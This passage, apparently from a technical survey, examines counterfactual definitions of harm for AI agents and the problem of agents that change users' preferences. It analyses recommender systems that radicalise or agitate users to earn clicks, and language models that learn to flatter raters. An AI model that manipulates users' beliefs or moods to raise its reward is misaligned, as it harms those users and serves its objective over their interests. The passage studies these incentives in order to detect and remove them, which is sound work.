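Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at a daily dose of a milligrams:

Y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here f is a smooth curve that lets the effect level off and then decline at high doses, and ε is noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are random, and the harm calculation treats their variation as differences in how patients respond. The default is a dose of zero, and the utility is the improvement in symptoms.

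The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues find that a lower dose can halve the harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by 2%.

These percentages are striking partly because the harm is so small. With the published parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is 10.4 points on the symptom scale, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. About 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse than if they had taken nothing. This is why λ has to be as large as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg. The utility function leaves out side effects, which might matter more to patients when choosing a dose.

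Richens and colleagues use the same model to argue that a factual objective can fail when the environment changes. In the original model, the variance of the outcome rises with the dose, so a variance-averse agent chooses a lower and less harmful dose. They then add a noise term η(10 − 0.5a), where η has a standard normal distribution, so that outcomes vary most among untreated patients. They state that a variance-averse agent will now choose a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the dose with the greatest average effect.

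Whether this is true depends on how a patient's outcomes at different doses are related. With β = 0.5, the variance-averse agent chooses about 17 mg. The table gives the expected harm at both doses under two models.

| Model of the noise | Harm at 17 mg | Harm at 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| η is separate from the variation in drug response | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| One noise term drives both | 0.14 | 0.10 |

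Richens and colleagues' printed equation has a separate noise term, η, which makes the lower dose less harmful, contrary to their claim. The claim would hold if a single noise term drove all the dose-dependent variation. Both models give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so we couldn't tell which is right from a trial that assigns each patient one dose. The example therefore doesn't show what it was meant to, but it illustrates the point behind Theorem 4 well.

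### Repeated decisions

For an agent that acts many times, Richens and colleagues put the harm penalty into the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the long-run value of an action. The value of taking action a in state s becomes

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) [R(a, s, s′) − λ h(a, s, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(a′, s′)].

The outer sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the inner one over the agent's next actions a′. R is the immediate reward, π is the agent's policy and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The harm h is the measure described earlier that applies the default afresh at each step. Richens and colleagues suggest using the equation to train agents that plan treatment for depression, with standard treatment rules as the default.

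This per-step default misses delayed harm, as in the earlier example of opening advice and trust. A delayed loss still lowers the agent's later rewards, but the agent gives it a weight of 1 instead of 1 + λ.

Suppose the opening advice is worth 0.5 to every user, but also causes 48% of them to follow a product recommendation that leaves them worse off by 1. Suppose also that there is no discounting (γ = 1). The average user gains 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02, and the step-by-step harm is zero, so the agent gives the advice however large λ is. Over the whole conversation, 48% of users lose 0.5 and the other 52% gain 0.5, so the expected harm is 0.24 and the expected benefit is 0.26. An agent that compared whole conversations would give no advice if λ were above about 0.08.

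### Should decisions depend on what would have happened?

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) call the whole approach "dangerously misguided" and criticize Richens and colleagues, among others. They argue that a doctor should choose the treatment with the best expected outcome given what she knows about the patient. Any other rule leads to fewer recoveries, which they find hard to defend as ethical.

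In their main example, 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% recover without it. Suppose the drug cures 49% who would not have recovered without it, and prevents recovery in the 21% who would have. A doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit (λ = 2 in the harm-penalised utility) will compare 0.49 with 3 × 0.21 = 0.63 and withhold the drug. The recovery rate will then be 21% instead of 49%.

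The figures for benefit and harm come from Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), which defends the use of counterfactuals. They make the same point about drug trials that Kallus makes about A/B tests, arguing that a drug whose benefits and harms cancel out offers an individual patient very different risks and opportunities from one that does nothing. They also argue that we can learn more about individual responses by combining trials with records of what happened when patients chose for themselves.

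In the example, 70% of men choose the drug when they are free to, and 49% of all men both choose it and recover. If every man were given the drug, still only 49% would recover, so none of the men who decline it would recover if they took it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who choose it would recover without it. Women have the same results in the trial, but their records imply that the drug harms none of them.

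Dawid and Senn reply that the useful information here is what the patient wants. If doctors give the drug only to the men who would choose it, 70% of men recover, and nobody has to weigh harm against benefit. They also doubt that trials and records cover similar enough patients for the calculation to work. The harm estimate still seems useful in this example, because it shows that some men need a different treatment and that it is worth finding out which ones. If a doctor can't find out, there is a strong argument for giving every man the drug.

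*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) gives an alternative, "interventionist" definition of harm that supports the same point. A treatment harms a patient in this sense if her expected utility is lower with it than without it, given the features her doctor can use. An assistant that knows nothing about its users harms nobody in this sense by giving everyone verdicts, because the verdicts raise their chance of being right. If it could recognise the users who would be right without its verdicts, giving those users verdicts would be harmful on both definitions.

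Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but raise two problems for the counterfactual one. If the outcome is death, policies that maximise a counterfactual utility will in general lead to more deaths. The value of such a policy also depends on unobserved potential outcomes, so nobody can check by direct observation how well it has worked. They add that doctors can meet the accepted standard of care with a treatment that is as good as the alternative on average, even if it leaves some patients worse off.

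The first problem doesn't arise when the least harmful option is also among the best on average, as with evidence and verdicts. The second is harder to avoid, because a company could measure whether its assistant's users were right more often, but it couldn't confirm that a harm penalty had reduced the number who lost a right answer unless it trusted its causal model.

A separate dispute is about whether counterfactual preferences are coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds to an example from the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which a player of Russian roulette can choose a 1/6 or a 1/7 chance of death. If the outcomes of the two choices are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that choosing the 1/7 risk saves the player when the other choice would have killed him, and a 5/42 chance that it kills him when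 the other choice would have spared him. If the 1/6 risk is the default, an agent with λ above 0.2 will stick with it, which seems absurd.

Koch and colleagues answer that the same preference can be reasonable in another setting. Suppose a judge must choose between releasing a defendant and requiring cash bail, and the bad outcome is arrest for a new crime. Bail prevents an arrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. The judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that the state causes by imposing bail than to the arrests that bail prevents. Koch and colleagues also prove that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory if we treat them as preferences over all of a person's potential outcomes, not just the one that occurs. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt such preferences, because the axioms allow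 almost any utility function, including the one that favours the riskier game.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's own solution is to give each person a probability of survival under each choice and compare the probabilities. The player then chooses the 1/7 risk. But Koch and colleagues show that, for two options and under mild conditions, this method always recommends the same choice as some ordinary utility function, so it no longer gives harm special weight.

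Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that comparing treatments by harm can lead in a circle. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6), and imagine three treatments:

- no treatment, with a 1/6 chance of outcome 1 and a 5/6 chance of outcome 4;
- strong antibiotics, with an even chance of outcome 2 or 5;
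- weak antibiotics, with a 5/6 chance of outcome 3 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 6.

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the new one helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

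This rule counts patients and ignores how much each of them gains or loses. The harm-penalised utility includes those amounts, and an agent that maximises it never returns to a treatment it has abandoned, even if each newly adopted treatment becomes the next default. The default has no harm compared with itself, so a new treatment can only have a higher expected V if its expected utility is higher too. Expected utility therefore rises with every switch. However, the agent can get stuck with the treatment it started with. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three tuberculosis treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, and each harms some patients compared with either of the others, so the agent won't switch for any positive λ.

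## Direct and indirect harm, and a rival definition

Counterfactual harm compares everything that happened with everything that would have happened under the default action. This comparison can go wrong when one bad event prevents another. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob loses his clubs either way, so Alice's theft causes no counterfactual harm, yet most people would say she harmed him.

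Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption. Richens and colleagues respond by measuring an action's effect along only some causal routes. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern propose a different definition of harm.

### Changing the action along chosen routes

Path-specific effects came up earlier, when holding a user's trust fixed showed how much of an effect bypassed it. To calculate one, we:

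1. run the model with the actual action and record the value of every variable;
2. choose the arrows that will carry the change of action;
3. run the model again with the default action, giving each variable the new values of its causes along the chosen arrows and the recorded values along the others;
4. compare the two outcomes.

The recorded values are the reference values for the routes we leave out. If g is the set of chosen arrows, Richens and colleagues define the path-specific harm as

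h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_{ā,g} = y\* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

The only change from the ordinary definition is that Y_{ā,g} replaces Y_ā. If g contains every arrow, the two are the same.

In the stolen clubs example, let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve robs him and B be 1 if he keeps his clubs. Eve robs him only if Alice doesn't, so E := 1 − A. Bob keeps the clubs only if neither of them robs him, so B := (1 − A)(1 − E). His utility is B, and the default action is A = 0. Alice's action affects Bob directly (A → B) and through Eve (A → E → B).

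| Routes that carry the change | Alice, as far as the clubs are concerned | Eve | Bob's clubs | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | robs | does nothing | lost | |
| Both (total harm) | does nothing | robs | lost | 0 |
| A → B only (direct harm) | does nothing | does nothing | kept | 1 |
| A → E → B only (indirect harm) | robs | robs | lost | 0 |

The direct and indirect harm don't add up to the total. Alice's theft leaves Bob worse off by 1 if Eve isn't going to rob him. Keeping Eve away leaves him better off by 1, but only if Alice doesn't steal his clubs. This benefit cancels the direct harm in the total, but the indirect harm doesn't include it because it is calculated with Alice's theft still happening.

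AI assistants could pre-empt one another in the same way. In the yes/no example, suppose the user would ask a rival assistant if hers gave no verdict, and the rival makes exactly the same mistakes. Her assistant's verdict then has no total effect on her answer. But if we hold the rival's involvement fixed at none, the verdict has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4, as before. Each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own product would help nobody, although 10% of users get a wrong answer they would have avoided if neither product existed.

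### Preventing something worse

Richens and colleagues also discuss two cases in which Alice's action prevents a worse one by Eve. In the first, Bob has $2, and Alice, a thief, notices that Eve is about to steal all of it. Alice steals $1 first, after which Eve can't rob him. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob so that he dies painlessly.

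One causal model fits both cases, with Y standing for how well things turn out for Bob.

| Y | Theft | Shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (nobody acts) | Bob has $2 | Bob lives |
| 1 (Alice acts) | Bob has $1 | Bob dies painlessly |
| 0 (Eve acts) | Bob has nothing | Bob dies under torture |

Alice's action leads to Y = 1. If she had done nothing, Eve would have acted and Y would have been 0, so the total harm is 0 and the total benefit is 1. If Alice had done nothing and Eve had still not acted, Y would have been 2, so the direct harm is 1.

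Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. To match these intuitions, Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They argue that the effect on Eve matters in the shooting because it was Alice's reason for firing. They add that the shot is still directly harmful, and that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm we mean.

This explanation is weaker than it seems, because in their version of the theft, Alice also acts when she does because of Eve. The difference is that the thief wants Bob's money, while the shooter wants to spare him pain. If the thief had taken $1 to save Bob from losing both, many people would excuse her too, yet the equations and outcomes would be the same. The choice of route seems to depend on Alice's motive, which isn't in the model.

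*A Causal Analysis of Harm* makes the more general objection that a free choice of routes lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply, as they do about defaults, that the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify the route either. This is a fair defence of the calculation. But if the modeller chooses the route, the two cases give us no evidence for the measure, because when one figure indicates harm and the other doesn't, one of them is bound to match our intuition.

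A rule fixed in advance would be more informative. Richens and colleagues suggest finding an action's intrinsic harm by leaving out routes that pass through other agents' actions. This rule gives the intuitive answer for both thefts but not for the shooting, so it would need an exception for people who act to protect the victim. An AI agent's reasons may be hard to establish, so it seems safer to report both figures.

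### Harm as causing a bad outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* starts from the idea that harm is something an agent causes. Any good definition of causation already has to deal with pre-emption, where an event causes an outcome that would have happened anyway. The paper uses Halpern's definition, under which action a rather than a′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if switching from a to a′ gives o′ when we hold some choice of other variables at their actual values. "But-for" causation is the special case in which we hold nothing fixed.

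An action harms a person, on this account, if two conditions are true:

- the outcome is worse for her than a default utility d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

In the stolen clubs example, if we hold Eve's inaction fixed and switch Alice's action, Bob keeps his clubs. If d is the utility of having them, Alice harmed him. This agrees with the direct harm, but we didn't have to choose a causal route to get it.

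The best argument for the definition is that it applies the same search to every case and borrows its theory of causation from work that had nothing to do with harm. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, killing people whom a rebel group was about to kill. It would be hard to accept a definition on which the drone harmed nobody. The default utility stops the definition from treating every failure to benefit someone as harm.

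For cases where an action prevents a worse outcome, the paper adds strict harm. An action is strictly harmful only if the person would also have been at least as well off had the agent actually taken the alternative, with nothing held fixed. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is on course to hit a stationary car within 8 seconds, but Bob, the driver of the self-driving car, may need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is uninjured, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

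If the car's only options were to hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If we add this option and believe him, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options belong in the model, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

It doesn't separate the theft of $1 from the mercy shooting either. If the default is Y = 2, both are harmful and neither is strictly harmful. To get different verdicts, we would need different defaults, perhaps because Bob could expect to keep his $2 but not to survive his capture. The modeller could then choose defaults to fit each case, just as they could choose routes.

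### Default utility and the amount of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into a number. If an action causes outcome o rather than o′, its harm relative to o′ is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u is the person's utility. The harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. (Richens and colleagues misplace a bracket when they print this formula, but they apply it correctly to an example below.)

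Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20 and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d = 0.2. A customer with only $5 in cash does no harm by leaving all of it, because she couldn't have left more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. A customer with $30 does no harm by leaving $20, although the waiter would have preferred $30.

The tip shows how a default utility differs from a default action. A default action specifies what the agent would have done, so the resulting utility can vary from person to person. A default utility is a threshold, and there may be no action that reaches it.

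The threshold can decide which action causes less harm. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her completely (1) or kills her (0). Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, medication has an expected harm of 0.45 and surgery 0.05. If she has got used to living with the medication and the default is 0.5, medication has no harm and surgery still has 0.05. (For full health, Beckers and colleagues give figures that would come to 0.5 and 0.1. These don't follow from their formula, but the ranking is the same.)

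The two approaches also differ on the medical example behind the yes/no question. In that example, treatment 1 either cures patients or does nothing, and treatment 2 either cures or kills them.

| Action | Harm compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | Harm with recovery as the default utility (Beckers and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
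| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The 0.46 figure isn't in either paper, but it follows from the definition, since half of patients die untreated and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16 because 20% of patients die after it, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them. Treatment 2 has a harm of 0.20 because everyone it kills counts. The 4% of all patients who would have died under any of the three options count too, because the drug killed them before the disease could. Under but-for causation, both treatments would have a harm of 0.16.

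The remaining difference depends on how we model the allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues say that when both treatments would have failed, nothing we can hold fixed would save a patient who got treatment 1. But suppose treatment 2 would cure anyone who didn't have the reaction. We can then hold the absence of a reaction fixed, switch her to treatment 2 and save her. This raises the harm of treatment 1 to 0.20, so the definition no longer distinguishes the two treatments.

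Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so withholding treatment looks better than giving treatment 2. That is true if the doctor only minimises harm. But an agent with the harm-penalised utility would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

Beckers and colleagues let the modeller weight the probabilities when combining harms across uncertain outcomes. They imagine a driverless car that has one fatal crash per million trips at the speed limit and one per two million at 80% of that speed. The lower speed has the higher expected utility in their example, although most people prefer the higher speed. Treating these small probabilities as zero reproduces that preference, and people tend to discount risks that they know from experience. But this seems a poor basis for designing a car, since the higher speed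 would cause 500 more fatal crashes in a billion trips. Richens and colleagues also point out that it isn't clear how to choose the weights systematically.

A more useful addition is a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on an identifiable group. Richens and colleagues' measure doesn't include one, and an assistant that mainly misled older users could have the same average harm as one that misled people at random.

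### Counterexamples on both sides

Richens and colleagues' best counterexample is about a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to swim out to him, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

The soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so it seems wrong to say that the officer harmed him. But the rival definition counts the officer's decision as harmful, because if we hold the first sharpshooter's inaction fixed and switch to a rescue attempt, the soldier survives. The decision even counts as strictly harmful, because the soldier would have been no worse off after a real attempt. Richens and colleagues are mistaken when they write that strict harm leaves no role for variables held fixed.

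The example is hard to answer because it closely resembles the stolen golf clubs. In both, the action prevents someone else from bringing about the same result. But Alice takes the clubs herself, whereas the officer's choice leads to the soldier's death only through the sharpshooters. If we leave out every route through another person, the direct harm is 1 for Alice and 0 for the officer. The rival definition can't make this distinction because it lets us hold one sharpshooter fixed and not the other.

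In another example, Alice doesn't give Bob a golf club, which she has no obligation to do. Neither knows that Eve is planning to rob him and that a club would have scared her off. Eve's robbery clearly harms Bob, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. Alice could have prevented that outcome, so by this standard she harmed him too. If her action is instead compared with a default action of not giving him the club, her harm is zero.

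Beckers and colleagues could use one default utility to judge Alice and another to judge Eve. But the right default for Alice would depend on what she owed Bob, and we can express that more simply with a default action.

The third example is less convincing. Bob has $1, Alice steals $K from him through his credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K. He ends up with $1, so under the rival definition with a default of $1, Alice did no harm. To get a harm of K, the default would have to be 1 + K or more, which is odd because the default would then depend on how much Alice chose to steal. Richens and colleagues get K by holding Eve's gift fixed. But the rival definition also gives K if we keep the default at $1 and measure Bob's wealth before Eve's gift.

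Conversely, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* relies on the earlier objection about a patient whom the standard treatment hurts. If the default utility is set by her condition before treatment, the doctor harmed her, because the treatment left her worse off. But a default action of no treatment gives the same verdict, so the example is a good reason not to automatically use the recommended action as the default, but it doesn't count against default actions in general.

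### Computational cost

The search means the modeller doesn't have to choose a route, but it can take a lot of computation. With 20 other yes/no variables in the model, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of variables we could hold fixed for each alternative action. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Calculating the amount of harm is similarly hard. Any general method is likely to take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

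They expect this to matter little in practice, because most models of harm will have few variables. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes. But the drug model isn't a strong example, because it contains no intermediate variables to hold fixed. We would only need to find the best dose for each setting of the noise terms, which is easy for a smooth curve. The problem is more serious for a long conversation, where each reply and each change in the user's beliefs could be a separate variable.

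Richens and colleagues' measure requires only one alternative action and one chosen set of routes for each setting of the noise terms. Averaging over those settings can still be slow in a large model. Beckers and colleagues note that their definition also becomes feasible to compute with but-for causation, which they think is often good enough.

### Which definition later work uses

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use a model of the world to verify that an AI system meets a safety specification. An appendix gives a default-utility definition of harm for use in such specifications. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Halpern is a co-author, so the paper's use of this definition is not an independent endorsement.

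The appendix simplifies causation to the but-for kind, which makes harm much easier to compute but gives up the definition's main advantage. Under this simplification, Alice's theft of the golf clubs no longer counts as harm, because Bob would have lost them to Eve anyway. The authors call their definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

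Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) define both kinds of harm in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* to study what an AI system's behaviour reveals about how harmful it believes its decisions are. Their main measure is counterfactual harm compared with a baseline decision, calculated in the system's own model of the world. In an appendix, they add a "causal harm gap", the probability that a decision would have led to a bad outcome in cases where the baseline decision led to a good one. They link this measure to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

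This second measure has no default utility and holds no variables fixed, so it can't handle pre-emption either. If there are no hidden common causes, it equals the expected counterfactual harm divided by the probability of a good outcome under the baseline. For verdicts in the yes/no example, it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, the same as Straitouri and colleagues' version of harm for a user who was right on their own.

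## When the agent changes what the user wants

So far, we have measured harm by applying a single utility function for the user to both what happened and what would have happened under the default. This method fails when the agent changes what the user wants, because her utility function is then one of the outcomes, and she later judges the action by her changed utility function.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice would then end up eating badly but feeling content. This outcome would satisfy her final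 preferences, but it might have horrified her earlier self.

### A model with changing preferences

Developers usually model an agent that acts repeatedly with a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. The index θ stands for the user's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The agent's action can influence both the next state of the world and her next cognitive state:

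T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Like trust in the earlier example, θ is an outcome of one action and part of the context for the next.

The notation lets us evaluate any event under any θ, including one that the user doesn't have at the time. For example, we can ask how Alice's earlier self would rate a meal that her later self enjoys. Treating θ as part of the state and keeping a single reward function would not avoid the choice of which preferences to use. That function would still have to score each meal by some version of Alice's preferences, but the choice would be less explicit.

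In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He values each action as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

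Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for ten steps, and the default is to do nothing. We can calculate the harm or benefit in several ways.

| Whose preferences we use | Total if it shows them | Total if it does nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's | −1,000 | 100 | harm of 1,100 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | 1,000 | −1,000 | benefit of 2,000 |
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 100 | benefit of 700 |
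| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 100 | benefit of 900 |

The actions and the default are the same in every row, so a causal model can't settle the matter even if it predicts perfectly how Bob will change. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning no policy is best under every reward function the user could come to have.

### Why current and initial preferences both go wrong

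It may seem natural to score each step by the preferences the user has at that step:

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed over the steps t.

Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-run clicks use something close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. (Clicks can be misleading even about that. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 theory paper, considers users whose engagement is out of proportion to what they value, and asks what such a user must do to align the algorithm with her interests.)

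Over n steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing earns 10n, so showing them earns more whenever n is at least 3. The system takes a loss on the first step to make Bob easier to please afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for users who can change once, irreversibly, in a deterministic environment. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

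Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait briefly interests a user but makes her trust the recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will keep recommending it, while one that plans further ahead will account for the lost trust. This was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. A longer horizon can remove one kind of influence but make another worthwhile for the system.

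The designer could instead score every step by the user's initial preferences, θ₀. The system would then leave natural Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one. If he returned to his natural state by chance, it would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, although by then he would object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because a conspiracy theorist will ask to remain one.

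An agent that serves the user's initial preferences won't necessarily preserve them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a user named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it and value each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him at it. It changes his preferences because that is how it satisfies the old ones, and it would make the same choice however miserable he later became.

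### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose user can change.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user's at that step | often rewards changing them |
| Final reward | the user's at the end | ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | the user's at the start | locks them in, or changes them as in Derek's case |
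| Natural shifts reward | those she would have had by then if the agent had done nothing | can't credit improvements on the natural course, and fails for Derek too |
| Constrained real-time reward | the user's at that step, but the agent may not alter how they evolve | often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | the user's now, looking one step ahead | allows clickbait and limits what the agent can do |
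| Privileged reward | one set that the designer considers correct | someone has to choose it, and serving it may change the user |
| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have | often leaves inaction as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment they compare either risk undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious. One of them judges the agent's actions by the preferences the user ends up with. It matters in practice because it resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback. People rate a reply after reading it, so a reply can score well by persuading them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models flatter their users.

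ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every θ the user could reach,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop),

where EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that meet this condition, the designer picks one that no other can improve on for one version of the user without making things worse for another. This allows welcome influence, which is often the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. In Bob's case, however, only inaction qualifies, because natural Bob loses 110 whenever the system shows him a conspiracy theory. It qualifies even though the conspiracy theorist values it at −100 a step, since the condition compares every policy with inaction.

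Carroll and colleagues say ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any version of the user, but the guarantee concerns expected utility and doesn't rule out counterfactual harm. In the yes/no example, giving everyone a verdict would pass the test because it raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, although it misleads 10% of users.

There may be no formula that gives the right answer every time. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10; when energised, she values them at 100 and −100. Bob's numbers are the same, yet many people who want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. Any rule based only on the states, actions and rewards must give the same answer in both cases.

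One reply is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are usually false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could identify and include everything relevant. The same difficulty arose with the theft and the mercy shooting, which shared a causal model but prompted different judgements.

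Some researchers would explicitly choose the direction in which the user's preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran) treats alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop rather than satisfying fixed ones. Someone would still have to decide which developments are good. Another approach avoids that judgement by trying to remove the agent's reason for changing the user.

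### Detecting a reason to change the user

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the user if it changes the probability distribution over the sequence of her cognitive states, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences her. The definition counts side effects as well as changes that help the agent reach its goal.

Everitt and colleagues single out the changes that help the agent. Suppose D is the agent's decision, X is some variable and U is the agent's utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is a decision d for which

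E_{π\*}[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E_{π\*}[U | observations].

The right side is the utility the agent expects when it acts optimally. The left side is the utility it expects when it still acts optimally but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on X affects its expected utility.

For example, a recommender can show a reader a neutral post, which leaves her calm, or a political one, which agitates her. Her probability of clicking depends on both the post and her mood.

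| | Calm | Stirred up |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Political post | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The recommender does best by showing the political post, which gets a click with probability 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the neutral post. If we keep the political post but give the reader the mood she would have had after the neutral one, the probability falls to 0.5. The political post is therefore worth showing only because of its effect on her mood, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her mood.

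Everitt and colleagues prove that we can check for such incentives with the diagram alone. A diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if the arrows lead from the decision to X and on to a utility node. The reader's mood lies on such a path, but her original opinion doesn't, because the posts can't affect it. This holds even though the recommender might get more clicks if it could choose her original opinion.

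The test requires no numbers, so it is useful early in a design. If there is no path, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, the incentive exists in some models with that diagram but may not exist in the one at hand. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. If a calm reader clicked on the political post with probability 0.69, the diagram would look the same, but the recommender would gain only 0.01 from changing her mood.

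To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict whether the reader would click if she still held her original opinion, so no causal path to the reward would run through her changed opinion. But the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the recommender offered it by itself.

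### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea by dividing the state of the world into a "delicate" part, Z, and a robust part, S. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and an agent could easily damage it by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a designer to rank them. A market price may be another, because the law might forbid a trading agent to move it on purpose.

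The agent then maximises a path-specific objective. It scores an action by that action's effect on its reward along the routes that avoid Z. Up to a constant, the score is

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε),

where a is the action, π is the policy the agent expects to follow later, ε is the noise, and Z_ā is the value the delicate variables would have had under the default action ā. As with any path-specific effect, we hold the delicate variables at these values while everything else responds to a.

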